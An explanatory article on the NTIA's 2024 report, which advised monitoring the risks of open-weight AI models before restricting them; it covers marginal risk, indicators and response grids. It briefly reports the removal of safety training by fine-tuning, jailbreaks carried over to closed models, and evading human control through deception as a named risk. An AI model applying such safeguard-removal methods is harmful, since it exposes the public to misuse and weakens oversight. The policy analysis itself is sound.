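# The NTIA's 2024 recommendation to monitor the risks of open-weight AI models before restricting them

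## What the Commerce Department was asked about open-weight models

On 30 July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published its advice to President Biden on whether the government should stop companies from letting the public download their most powerful AI models. The NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) recommended against restricting such releases yet. Under its plan, the government would gather evidence about the risks and consider restrictions only if that evidence crossed certain thresholds.

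An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very long calculation that turns an input, such as a user's question, into an output. The numbers that fix the calculation are the model's weights, also called parameters. The developer sets them by running the model on large amounts of text and repeatedly adjusting the weights until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. The weights then determine most of what the model can do and much of what it will refuse to do. Kimi K3, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). The French company Mistral followed in October with a model of 1 trillion, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Weights are ordinary data, and at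 one byte each, a trillion of them take up about a terabyte, which fits on a single disk.

Most people use such models through the developer's own service, either by typing into a website or by having their software send requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another. The model runs on computers the developer controls, and the developer keeps the weights and sends back only the answer. A model available only in this way is called closed. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights, often on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anyone can then download them and use the model without the developer's service.

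An open-weight model need not be fully open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The NTIA treated openness as a spectrum. A developer can share code, data or documentation as well as weights, give weights only to vetted researchers, widen access in stages, or attach a licence that forbids certain uses, though such licences are hard to enforce. The agency nevertheless focused on weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) draws the line there because many of the dangers that people attribute to open models arise from the developer giving up exclusive control once the weights are out.

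### What a release changes

The NTIA named three consequences of making weights widely available. The one with the widest effects is that users can change the model. They can fine-tune it (train it a little further on their own data, such as text in a language the developer neglected), quantize it (store each weight less precisely, so the model runs on cheaper hardware), prune it (delete some of the weights) or merge it with other models. All of this takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch, and the NTIA expected the gap to widen.

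The same techniques can remove safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but a user who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing and share the altered copy. A think-tank article, CFG's *Can open-weight models ever be safe*, reported thousands of such variants on Hugging Face. Closed models are vulnerable too, because people can "jailbreak" them with cleverly worded prompts and some developers let customers fine-tune them through an API. But a company that hosts a model can screen what users send and add safety examples to their fine-tuning data. The NTIA judged that neither measure works reliably on a model whose weights are public.

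The developer also loses the ability to see and control what users do. Kapoor and colleagues distinguished three places where an open-weight model may run: the user's own machine, a general cloud service, and a company that specialises in hosting models. By default, the developer can't observe use in any of them, and only the specialised hosts are realistic partners for monitoring. The company behind a closed model can fix a fault once for all users, but a corrected open-weight model reaches only those who choose to install it, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) noted in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. This admission comes partly from a company that releases weights, since the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote the framework jointly with Concordia AI, a safety organisation.

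Finally, the model runs on hardware that the user owns or rents, so a hospital or a bank can use it without sending confidential records to an AI company. The same privacy also hides misuse. It is more limited for the largest models, which need data-centre hardware and expertise that few individuals have. The NTIA observed that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal tools such as takedown requests can work.

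### Why nobody can take a release back

A developer can delete a model's files from Hugging Face, but people who have already downloaded them can keep and share their copies. The NTIA's example was Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral released in December 2023 through BitTorrent, a protocol in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so no single party can stop its distribution. Even restricted releases can spread this way. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in early 2023, but by March the weights had leaked online.

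A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) pointed out in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that a poor decision in one country therefore creates risks in every other country indefinitely. Kapoor and colleagues pointed to a benefit of this permanence. Companies regularly retire their closed models, which makes experiments that relied on them impossible to repeat, while an open-weight model stays available to anyone who wants to check a result.

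Whether a model is "widely available" depends partly on platforms. GitHub, the code-hosting company, told the NTIA that most files on the internet sit in obscurity and that platforms largely determine what people find. If so, removing a model from the main platforms would reduce its use even though copies survived. But removal would not recall those copies, and it would have the least effect on determined users who already have the file. Restrictions therefore work best on models whose weights are still private, which the government must judge before the public has seen what they do.

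### The order and the consultation

Section 4.6 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, dealt with AI models whose weights are widely available. Biden acknowledged both "substantial benefits to innovation" and "substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards", and gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to consult the public and report back. The Secretary was to consult the Secretary of State and act through the Assistant Secretary for Communications and Information, who heads the NTIA. The agency may seem an odd choice, since it advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. In the press release that accompanied its report, the NTIA (2024) described its work as largely broadband access, radio spectrum and public safety communications.

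The order confined the task to dual-use foundation models. A foundation model is, loosely, a general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks. To count as dual-use under the order, it had to satisfy all of the following:

- its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which the model learns from the data itself without human labels;
- it contains at least tens of billions of parameters;
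- it is applicable across a wide range of contexts;
- it performs at a high level, or someone could easily modify it to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

Biden's order gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws for powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. The definition covered models even if their developers had added safeguards. This and the wording about easy modification made it a good fit for open-weight models, which users can modify themselves.

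The size requirement fitted less well. The NTIA read it as a minimum of 10 billion parameters and conceded that this was a poor guide to ability. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat the older Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks, yet only the older model was large enough to qualify. The minimum also excluded many image generators, including those that people were already using to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. The agency applied the danger requirement loosely, and in practice it seems to have used "dual-use foundation model" to mean a large general-purpose model. It named Mixtral 8x7B as one, although it found that no model of the time helped with weapons of mass destruction beyond what the internet already offered.

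The Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, published the NTIA's request for comment on 26 February 2024, with responses due by 27 March. It had nine questions, most with several parts. The first asked how to define "open" and "widely available", and whether wide availability should depend on a certain number of recipients, such as 10,000 or a million. (The report later used a simpler definition: the developer has released the weights openly to the public, by download or otherwise.) The agency also asked how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, whether anyone can regain control of weights already in circulation and at what cost, and whether the amount of computation used in training would remain a useful measure of risk.

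The NTIA (2024) announced in April that it had received 332 written comments. It also held two public events. The executive order's deadline was 26 July 2024, and the NTIA published its report four days later.

### Marginal risk

Much of the argument since has turned on one idea in the report. Every capable AI model carries some risk, and so do search engines and libraries. The NTIA wanted to know what open weights add, and it called this addition the marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues had proposed such a test in February 2024, with two points of comparison: closed models, and existing technology such as web search. Commenters with quite different interests supported the approach, among them Meta, which releases weights, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on biological threats. The NTIA adopted it and made it stricter. In its version a risk counts as marginal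 only if it meets three conditions:

1. It is greater with open weights than it would be if the models were closed.
2. It is greater than the risk from non-AI technology and from AI models outside the order's definition, such as those below 10 billion parameters.
3. It comes from future releases, over and above the open-weight models already in circulation.

An example with invented numbers shows how the conditions work together. Suppose a developer plans to release the weights of a new model, and the worry is email fraud. The measure of risk is how many hours a criminal needs to write a hundred convincing messages, each aimed at a specific employee of a specific company. With the new model's weights on the criminal's own computer, the job takes 5 hours.

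| What the criminal would use otherwise | Hours needed | Hours the new model saves |
|---|---|---|
| The same model as a closed service, which refuses many requests and bans accounts | 15 | 10 |
| A search engine and no AI | 50 | 45 |
| A small model of 8 billion parameters | 20 | 15 |
| The best open-weight model already available | 6 | 1 |

The release looks dangerous compared with the closed service, the search engine and the small model, but nearly harmless compared with the open-weight model that the criminal can already download. Since a risk has to meet every condition, the result depends on the best available alternative. If *t* is the time with the new model and *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on are the times with the alternatives, the marginal saving is min(*b*₁, *b*₂, …) − *t*, which here is 6 − 5 = 1 hour. (The NTIA gave no formula, but its conditions imply this one.) Blocking the release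 would delay the criminal by one hour. If the best existing open-weight model had needed 14 hours, the delay would have been 9 hours.

If the closed service were so easy to jailbreak that the job took 5 hours there too, open weights would add no risk. The fraud would do the same harm, but it would be a reason for rules on all capable models, open or closed. The NTIA applied the same conditions to benefits, so better training for bank staff in recognising fraud, for example, counts as a benefit of open weights only to the extent that closed or existing models could not provide it.

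Under the third condition, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Ten releases that each save the criminal one hour would cut the job from 15 hours to 5, but none of them would have a marginal risk of more than one hour. The NTIA partly anticipated this problem. It warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one, and it wrote of judging "a specific future set" of models, which would allow the government to weigh the ten releases together. It did not say how large such a set should be or how far ahead it should reach. It admitted that evidence on all three conditions was hard to find because most research examined models that had already been released.

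### The options and the choice

The *Policy Approaches* chapter of the NTIA's report considered three options for the government. It could restrict the release of weights through bans, export controls, licences or compulsory staged release. It could keep evaluating the models and build the capacity to respond if one proved too dangerous. Or it could accept openness and leave matters to the market, perhaps promoting openness with subsidies and procurement rules.

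The NTIA chose to monitor the risks and stay ready to act. Its *Recommendations* explained that the evidence on marginal risk was not enough to show either that restrictions were appropriate in 2024 or that they never would be. The decision therefore let developers keep releasing weights for the time being, but left open the option of restricting future classes of models if the government concluded that their risks sufficiently outweighed their benefits.

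## The case for monitoring before restricting

Uncertain evidence alone does not favour waiting to restrict a technology. Drug regulators are uncertain about new medicines, and they keep them off the market until the manufacturer has shown that they are safe. The NTIA chose the opposite default for model weights, so it had to explain why allowing releases was the better response to uncertainty.

One reason the NTIA gave for monitoring first was that studying the models alone could not resolve the uncertainty about their risks. It argued that even if people could perfectly predict what future models could do, the models' added risk would be extremely hard to measure, because the effects also depend on how people and institutions use them. It compared AI with the World Wide Web, whose early advocates expected it to bring people together but did not foresee that it could also make them lonely.

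A ban would have made such forecasts harder to check. Outside researchers learn what a model can do by experimenting on its weights, and the NTIA considered access to weights necessary for most useful testing. Some of the evidence about the dangers of open-weight models came from such experiments. One team spent less than $200 to strip the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B while keeping its performance. A jailbreak that worked on Llama 2 also worked on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude, so open weights helped expose a weakness in closed products. The agency admitted that attackers can learn from these experiments too. The value of this research is a good argument against a general ban, but a weaker one against a narrow rule. If the government restricted only the most capable future models, researchers could still study the models already in circulation, and the agency accepted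 that targeted restrictions might have smaller drawbacks.

Waiting would also give the government time to hire technical specialists, social scientists, lawyers and policy analysts, who the NTIA expected would be able to target specific risks. The parameter minimum in Biden's order, already a poor guide to a model's abilities by 2024, showed the danger of setting thresholds early.

The delay would do little harm if the models of 2024 added little danger. By waiting, the government gives up control over whatever companies release in the meantime. The agency's position therefore depends on those releases not yet being dangerous and on officials noticing a dangerous model before it comes out.

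Finally, the NTIA argued that in many cases the government could reduce risk most effectively downstream of the model. A fraudulent email still has to get through a spam filter, and someone building a weapon still has to obtain materials. The agency suggested better phishing filters, limits on dangerous physical materials, stricter moderation on online platforms and support for victims. These measures also work against misuse of models that are already public and against people who use no AI at all. The NTIA thought that removing weights from public access would impose substantial burdens and should require significant evidence of risk.

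### What evidence a claim of added risk needs

Kapoor and colleagues had also examined why people who studied the dangers of open-weight models disagreed so much. They concluded that researchers were answering different parts of the question, and they proposed that anyone who claims an added risk should work through six steps, adapted from the way computer-security specialists analyse threats:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
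2. Describe the risk that already exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence that open-weight models add risk beyond this baseline.
5. Assess how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on two kinds of misuse, one of which was finding software flaws automatically. The attackers here range from lone hackers to states. They already have free tools for this, and defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws first. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in automating the search with open-weight models. They also doubted that closed models would stop such a search. They gave ChatGPT and Llama 2 code with a recently discovered buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program copies data without checking that there is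 room for it, and both models spotted it. A company that hosts a closed model would have trouble deciding whether to refuse this request, since programmers ask the same thing for good reasons. Kapoor and colleagues rated the added risk as low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools.

In the other case, sexual images of real people made without their consent, Kapoor and colleagues found considerable added risk. Users can fine-tune an open-weight image model to depict a specific person, and people with no technical skill can then use the result. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible. The researchers thought it could work better to crack down on models tailored for this purpose and on the distribution of the images.

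They then applied the six steps to seven earlier studies, one for each type of misuse, and judged six of them incomplete.

| Misuse | What the earlier study offered | Main gap that Kapoor and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised phishing emails | A clear account of how low-skilled criminals could use a model to write them | Whether the emails would get past existing filters |
| Malware | A broad description of the threat | How common such attacks already were, and any comparison with web searches or jailbroken closed models |
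| Disinformation | Evidence that models make propaganda cheaper to write | The cost of distributing it, and whether it works |
| Biological weapons | A clear threat, in which untrained people obtain a pandemic pathogen | Any comparison with what the internet already offers |
| Voice-cloning scams | Likely culprits, and ways to release models more cautiously | Much direct comparison with closed models |
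| Non-consensual sexual images | Evidence that open-weight models were driving growth in the services that make them | Comparison with closed models and photo-editing software |
| Child sexual abuse images | Evidence on all six steps, including that most computer-generated examples came from the open-weight Stable Diffusion models | None |

These gaps support the NTIA's view that the evidence was thin, but they don't show that the risk was small. Kapoor and colleagues noted that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed. Their method puts the burden of proof on whoever claims a danger, which suits a policy of waiting. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that release or host open-weight models, such as Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, though they wrote that their views were not necessarily those of their employers.

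They also listed limits of the method. It doesn't measure whether added benefits outweigh added risks, so it isn't enough to determine whether a developer should release a model. It covers only threats that someone has already thought of. It can show that developers and social media companies need to cooperate, but it can't make them do so.

### What the NTIA found on each risk in 2024

The agency's findings describe the models of mid-2024, and AI has improved greatly since then. The findings matter here because the agency based its decision to wait on them.

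On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the NTIA stated that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help than information on the internet did. The endnote to that sentence cites no supporting study and mentions a possible exception, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. The support probably came from a test published in January 2024 by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which the agency cited several times nearby. Kapoor and colleagues counted it as one of two recent studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. The agency added that information may not be the main obstacle, because an attacker still has to make the pathogen or chemical, which takes expertise and laboratory equipment.

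The finding was weaker for models that specialise in biology. These can help to design new proteins or organisms, whereas a language model mostly passes on what is already known. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told the NTIA that less than a month after the release of Evo, a model that works with DNA, RNA and proteins, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a type of virus that infects humans. The NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* cites another of the centre's comments, that no published study had measured how much tools like Evo, or training a large model on virology literature, would help someone to design a biological weapon. So "no uplift" was a reasonable reading of the existing tests, but they had not covered the most worrying cases. The NTIA warned that models with specialised training data or much better multi-step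 reasoning might be dangerous.

The agency called the added risk of hacking unclear and thought it would vary with the type of attack and the skill of the attacker. Hacking tools had been getting easier to obtain for years, so AI might only continue the trend. The agency expected the largest near-term effect in phishing and other attacks that trick people. There were some signs of real misuse. Llama 2 may have helped criminals steal employees' login details. OpenAI told the agency that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt hackers linked to foreign states who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and that this would have been impossible if the weights had been public. The NTIA added that these hackers' use of closed models suggests adversaries might use them even when open-weight ones are available.

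The agency found the clearest harm in sexual abuse imagery. It concluded that open-weight models had already added to the risk from closed models and older technology, because they let people make large amounts of realistic material depicting children or non-consenting adults at little or no cost. It feared that the volume would overwhelm police and online platforms' moderators. But the model it singled out, Stable Diffusion 1.5, has only 860 million parameters, too few to count as a dual-use foundation model. This harm was therefore a poor argument for the restriction the President had asked about, which would have covered only dual-use foundation models.

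The NTIA also considered the risk that "countries of concern", its term for rival states, could adapt American models instead of paying to train their own, and spend the savings on other work. They could use the models for military planning or drone swarms without the developers knowing. This could undercut American limits on exports of advanced chips, which aim to make such models expensive to develop. The agency noted that leading laboratories had built models on Llama 2's design with similar abilities. Yet it called the size of the effect on military and civilian research unknown, partly because nobody could say how much these countries would rely on American models rather than their own. The worry was more pressing because many American open-weight models were better at the time than most closed models from other countries.

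The NTIA was less worried about political deepfakes. People could already make them with closed tools, as someone did in January 2024 when a fake recording of Biden's voice discouraged people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. The agency reported that researchers disagreed about disinformation. Some expected AI to make propaganda cheaper and more persuasive, while others argued that the difficult part had always been spreading propaganda, not writing it. The agency said least about AI systems that escape human control, although Biden's order named this as a danger. It left the subject to an endnote, arguing that AI agents (systems that act on their own to complete a task) could not yet carry out complex or open-ended work.

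### The benefits on the other side

The NTIA weighed these risks against benefits that included improvements in safety. Companies can adapt open-weight models into tools that detect attacks on their networks, and independent auditors can use the weights to check a developer's safety claims. Researchers outside the large companies used Llama 2 to study reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method OpenAI had introduced for training models on people's judgements of their answers.

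The agency gave much weight to competition. Training a leading model had become too expensive for almost everyone. The agency pointed out that Meta expected to spend more than $7 billion on specialised AI chips in 2024. By comparison, the proposed National AI Research Resource, a public programme to give researchers computing power, was to receive $2.6 billion over six years. Open weights let universities, small companies and communities that large developers neglect start from a finished model. They could also reduce the number of products that depend on the same one or two closed models and so share their faults.

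The United States would also have more influence over international norms if other countries built their AI industries on American open-weight models. South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland already supported open models, and the NTIA saw cooperation with them as a way to strengthen alliances.

The NTIA qualified most of these claims. It thought open weights were unlikely to change who led the industry, because training a leading model still takes enormous computing power. A market with many open-weight models might also look more competitive than it was. Researchers need training data and computers as well as weights. The agency did not decide whether the benefits exceeded the risks, overall or in any one field, so its recommendation to wait did not depend on a finding that openness was good on balance.

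### What the NTIA conceded

The NTIA acknowledged weaknesses in its preferred option. Monitoring would probably require significant investment, because AI affects so many parts of government. The obligations it would impose on companies could be hardest on small ones, and forced disclosures might expose trade secrets. If done badly, monitoring could waste public money without reducing the risks much.

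More seriously, the NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively, and it made building that capacity a large part of its recommendation. The case for waiting depends on officials monitoring the risks. A government that neither restricts nor monitors has in effect chosen to accept openness, the option that the agency had considered and rejected.

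The agency also conceded that its inquiry gave relatively little insight into future releases. Unless research and monitoring improved, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after a company had released the dangerous model. The agency proposed testing the best closed models, whose abilities tend to appear in open-weight ones months or years later. The case for waiting therefore depends on dangerous abilities appearing first in closed models, and on someone testing for them there, so that the government is warned in time.

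### First reactions

Officials presented the recommendation as support for openness. In the NTIA's press release, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of "embracing openness", while the agency's head, Alan Davidson, also stressed monitoring. News outlets interpreted the message differently. PBS's *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now* (2024) emphasized the absence of restrictions. FedScoop's *Commerce report recommends government monitor open AI foundation model risks* described the result as ultimately inconclusive.

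Supporters of open models were pleased with the recommendation. Prem Trivedi, policy director of New America's Open Technology Institute, wrote in *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024) that the NTIA was right to focus on marginal risk and to start with rigorous evidence collection. Mozilla's *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI* (2024) welcomed the decision not to restrict open models and the plans for research, transparency and more expertise in government. The AI Alliance, an industry and research group, said it was particularly encouraged by the conclusion against restrictions. *NTIA's Balanced Approach*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, urged policymakers to heed the recommendation.

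Some of this praise came from people who had helped shape the argument. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, said in a statement carried by MeriTalk that there was not yet enough evidence of novel risks to justify new restrictions. He had co-written the framework with Kapoor and others. The center, Mozilla, the Open Technology Institute and Public Knowledge, a consumer-rights group, had all urged the agency to judge open-weight models by their marginal risk.

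A few supporters read more into the findings than the agency had stated. Nick Garcia of Public Knowledge said the agency had correctly found that many supposed justifications for restrictions lacked concrete evidence. That is accurate, but the agency was just as unwilling to say that restrictions would never be needed. Darío Gil, IBM's director of research, said in a statement for Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* that he hoped the government would now invest faster in open-source AI, but he did not mention monitoring.

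## How the monitoring was meant to work

In a fact sheet that accompanied the report, the NTIA (2024) called for an ongoing programme to collect evidence, evaluate it and act on it. Officials were to treat each risk separately, so they could conclude that open-weight models had become too dangerous in one field, such as biology, without restricting models that raised no such concern.

### Collecting evidence

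The agency started with disclosure, since officials can't judge a model's risks if they don't know how its developer built it or how people use it. It wanted the government to standardise the testing and auditing of models, encourage audits, and compel them where appropriate and where it had the authority. Section 4.2(a) of Biden's order already provided for the government to require developers of certain dual-use models to hand over information, including the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. In an earlier report on AI accountability, the NTIA had argued against relying only on companies' assessments of their own models.

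The NTIA especially wanted audits of closed models, since it expected open-weight models to catch up with the best of them within months or years. A dangerous ability found in a closed model could therefore appear later in an open-weight one, so the agency called such measurements leading indicators. It counted on the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that planned to test leading models before and after their release. It also wanted independent researchers to have access to certain closed models.

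Researchers still use closed models to anticipate the risks of open-weight ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) noted that developers of closed models had reported approaching critical risk thresholds, and inferred that open-weight models could soon cross them.

But such a forecast can understate the danger if testers examine a closed model with its safeguards in place. Tse and colleagues argued that evaluators should judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced user could make it do through fine-tuning. By the same reasoning, forecasting what a future open-weight model could do requires testing today's closed model without its safeguards. The NTIA's recommendations did not specify whether to test models with or without safeguards.

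The government was to decide which open-weight models should be tested before their developers published the weights, and to make the results public as far as possible. The NTIA did not say whether a developer would have to wait for the results, or what would happen if they were bad.

Research was meant to cover what the audits missed. The NTIA wanted government scientists to study whether models make it easier to build weapons, break into computers or deceive people. It pointed to a Department of Energy plan to use its supercomputers to assess the risks of dual-use models. Outside researchers would receive grants or computing time to study, among other things, how to reduce the risks of models whose weights were already public.

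All this evidence would feed a portfolio of risk cases, which was to include unlikely risks as well as likely ones. For each risk, the government would maintain:

- one or more leading indicators;
- a threshold for each indicator;
- a set of possible responses.

An indicator could be technical or societal. Technical indicators measure properties of the models, such as whether AI agents can change things in the outside world or how often a model makes things up. Societal indicators measure the conditions in which people use the models, such as how widely a system has spread or how easily people can buy a dangerous material. The risk depends on both. Instructions for making a poison are of little use to someone who can't get the ingredients, so the danger rises if a shop starts selling the ingredients, even if no model has improved.

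When an indicator reached its threshold, the government was to consider one or more of the responses listed for that risk. In setting thresholds, officials were to weigh the models' benefits, the expected abilities of future models, and the difficulty of enforcing a restriction at home and abroad. An endnote suggested that a restriction would face fewer legal challenges if its indicator was based on what a model does, such as evading human control, rather than on what it expresses.

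### How much time there is to act

The NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between when a new capability appears in leading closed models and when it appears in open-weight ones. Restrictions work best before an open-weight model has the capability, so the runway is roughly the time the government has to act. The government was to track it along with other differences between open-weight and closed models, such as limitations that persist in open-weight models and what their training data contain.

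Suppose, using invented numbers, that the runway is 12 months. If testers need 3 months to find a dangerous capability in a closed model, officials need 4 months to decide on a restriction, and the rule takes 6 months to come into force, the restriction arrives after 13 months, a month too late. The government could speed up these stages or set the threshold lower, so that a weaker version of the capability starts the process earlier. The agency recognised that the runway's length would affect how fast officials had to respond, but it did not name a minimum. One commenter had put the runway at six months to a year, and another at about a year and a half.

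### Why a count of parameters is a poor trigger

Officials also need a way to choose which models to examine. Biden's order relied partly on size, which the NTIA considered a poor guide because Llama 3 8B had outperformed the much larger Llama 2 70B. The NTIA cited a blog post for this comparison, but the benchmark scores on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3 8B* page support it. Among the versions Meta had tuned to follow instructions, the smaller model scored higher on all five tests, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects (68.4 against 52.9), and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks (62.2 against 25.6).

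Some biological models are also too small to meet the order's definition. Evo, which works with DNA, RNA and proteins, has about 7 billion parameters, and the NTIA thought it fitted most of the definition apart from its size. Some other biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters.

Counting the computation used in training has a similar weakness. The agency considered it a rough guide to ability and a reasonable way to pick out models for a closer look, but expected any purely numerical measure to go out of date. An endnote cited a rule of thumb from the former chief executive of Mosaic, an AI company, that the cost of training a model to a given ability falls by three quarters every year. At that rate, a model that costs $64 million to train today would cost $1 million in three years.

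According to the endnote, falling costs are a reason to narrow the definition and also a reason to widen it. If a rule covers every model above a certain level of ability, more developers come under it each year, until the government can no longer enforce it against all of them. But if the rule uses a fixed amount of computation or number of parameters, the models just below the line become more capable each year.

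The NTIA therefore listed ten factors for officials to consider together:

1. the number of parameters;
2. the computing resources needed to train the model;
3. the training data, including their size, quality and confidentiality, and how hard they would be to reproduce;
4. the model's architecture and training methods;
5. its versatility, meaning the types of task it can perform;
6. its potential risks, meaning specific harmful uses that people have identified;
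7. access and adoption, meaning how many people, organisations and systems use the model or feel its effects;
8. emergence, meaning the ability to perform tasks for which nobody explicitly trained it;
9. its measured performance on particular tasks, including how it interacts with people;
10. the types of information it can process, such as text, images or genetic data.

Evo falls below the order's minimum on the first factor, but officials would notice it under the sixth and tenth, since it processes genetic data and people have identified ways to misuse it. The agency did not rank the factors because their importance varies with the situation. Officials would need judgement to apply them, and two agencies could reasonably disagree about whether to monitor a particular model.

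The NTIA therefore emphasized staffing. It wanted to continue the hiring drive that Biden's order had begun, with lawyers advising on the consequences of both intervening and failing to intervene. It also warned that agencies would have to work together, because the effects of these models don't fall under any single agency.

### Acting on the evidence

Once an indicator crossed its threshold, officials were to consider intervening if the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits. The strictest restriction would bar anyone outside the developer from using a model, even through an API. A milder one would let the developer offer the model as a hosted service but not publish the weights. The government could also set guidelines for who may use which capabilities, and in what form, or require model-hosting platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites. The NTIA mentioned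 the Export Administration Act as a possible legal basis but did not examine the government's authority in detail. It said restrictions would depend heavily on cooperation from other countries.

Where a restriction was unjustified or unlawful, officials could use other measures. Besides better phishing filters, the agency suggested limiting access to datasets about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and designing interfaces that flag possible misinformation. If a risk was plausible but the evidence was thin, the government might offer researchers controlled access to the model or pay for studies of the risk.

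While it monitored the risks, the government was also to encourage openness, for instance through subsidies.

### The monitoring template

The NTIA's *Appendix* worked through the steps for one risk. AI models might let more people make a weapon, or let smaller teams make one with less coordination, which would make it more likely that a malicious person inside the United States would make and use one. The agency treated this separately from the risk that expert scientists might use AI to invent more potent weapons.

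The template has two indicators, each with four levels. The first is the training a person needs to make the weapon with the model's help. Its levels are a specialised doctorate or higher, a specialised master's degree, a specialised bachelor's degree or a hobbyist's knowledge, and an average adult's knowledge. The second is where the person can get the materials. At the most restricted level, only specialised suppliers sell them, under heavy regulation such as licences for both buyers and sellers. At the next two levels, these suppliers sell them under light regulation, such as purchase tracking, or without legal restrictions. At the least restricted level, the person can buy them at a local shop or find them through an internet search.

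To find the right level, evaluators could begin by red-teaming the most advanced open and closed models. Experts on the weapon in question would judge how much help the model added, what equipment the work required, and whether the model had found a way to use materials that are easier to buy. The possible responses are:

- **0:** do nothing;
- **1:** for certain classes of model, limit both the release of weights and the use of closed services;
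- **2:** make particular materials harder to obtain;
- **3:** require security controls when customers fine-tune closed models through an API on certain kinds of data, such as biological or chemical data.

The online version numbers the responses 1 to 4, which does not match its grid. Response 3 addresses a weakness of closed models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's safety training through its fine-tuning API, although doing so is much cheaper when the weights are public.

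The NTIA then matched each combination of levels to possible responses:

| Where a person can get the materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialised supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Specialised supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
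| Specialised supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The agency's own example concerns someone with a specialised master's degree who can use a language model to make a weapon, with materials from a specialised supplier who faces no legal restrictions. The cell contains "1 or 2", so the government should consider restricting certain models or restricting the materials. Moving one step from there changes the answer as follows:

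- If a bachelor's degree or a hobbyist's knowledge is enough, response 3 joins the list.
- If the job takes a doctorate, only response 2 remains, and officials would restrict the materials and leave the models alone.
- If a local shop sells the materials, response 3 joins the list.
- If suppliers must track purchases, nothing changes, and the choice is still 1 or 2.

In the grid, heavy regulation of the materials would bring the master's-degree case to 0, so officials who chose response 2 and regulated strictly enough would no longer need to restrict models. This would not be enough if a hobbyist or an average person could carry out the attack, because response 1 remains in both of those cells.

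Response 1 appears in eleven of the sixteen cells and is the only response in two. So although the NTIA recommended waiting, its sample plan would have the government consider restricting models in most of the situations the plan covered. The grid does not include estimates of how likely these situations are.

The template does not measure how severe the harm would be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes thresholds based on training computation or a model's capabilities from risk thresholds, which are based on the likelihood and severity of harm. The template is closest to a capability threshold, but it also includes the supply of materials. A weapon that could kill five people and one that could kill five million would fall in the same cell unless officials kept separate grids for them. The NTIA did suggest that evaluators might need several risk profiles.

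### A similar grid for hacking

The NTIA offered no grid for hacking. The one below is only an illustration of how an agency might build one, and its entries are invented. The columns show who can carry out a serious intrusion with AI's help. They borrow a classification from Tse and colleagues, who distinguished ordinary users relying on ready-made tools, skilled developers with modest computing power, professional engineering teams, and actors with resources comparable to an AI developer's. The rows are a societal indicator, the time that typical targets take to install a fix for a known flaw. The responses are:

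- **0:** do nothing;
- **1:** restrict the weights of a specific class of models;
- **2:** speed up repairs, for instance by giving defenders early access to new models;
- **3:** require closed services to check who is asking for help with hacking.

| Time targets take to install a fix | Ordinary user | Skilled developer | Professional team | Well-resourced actor |
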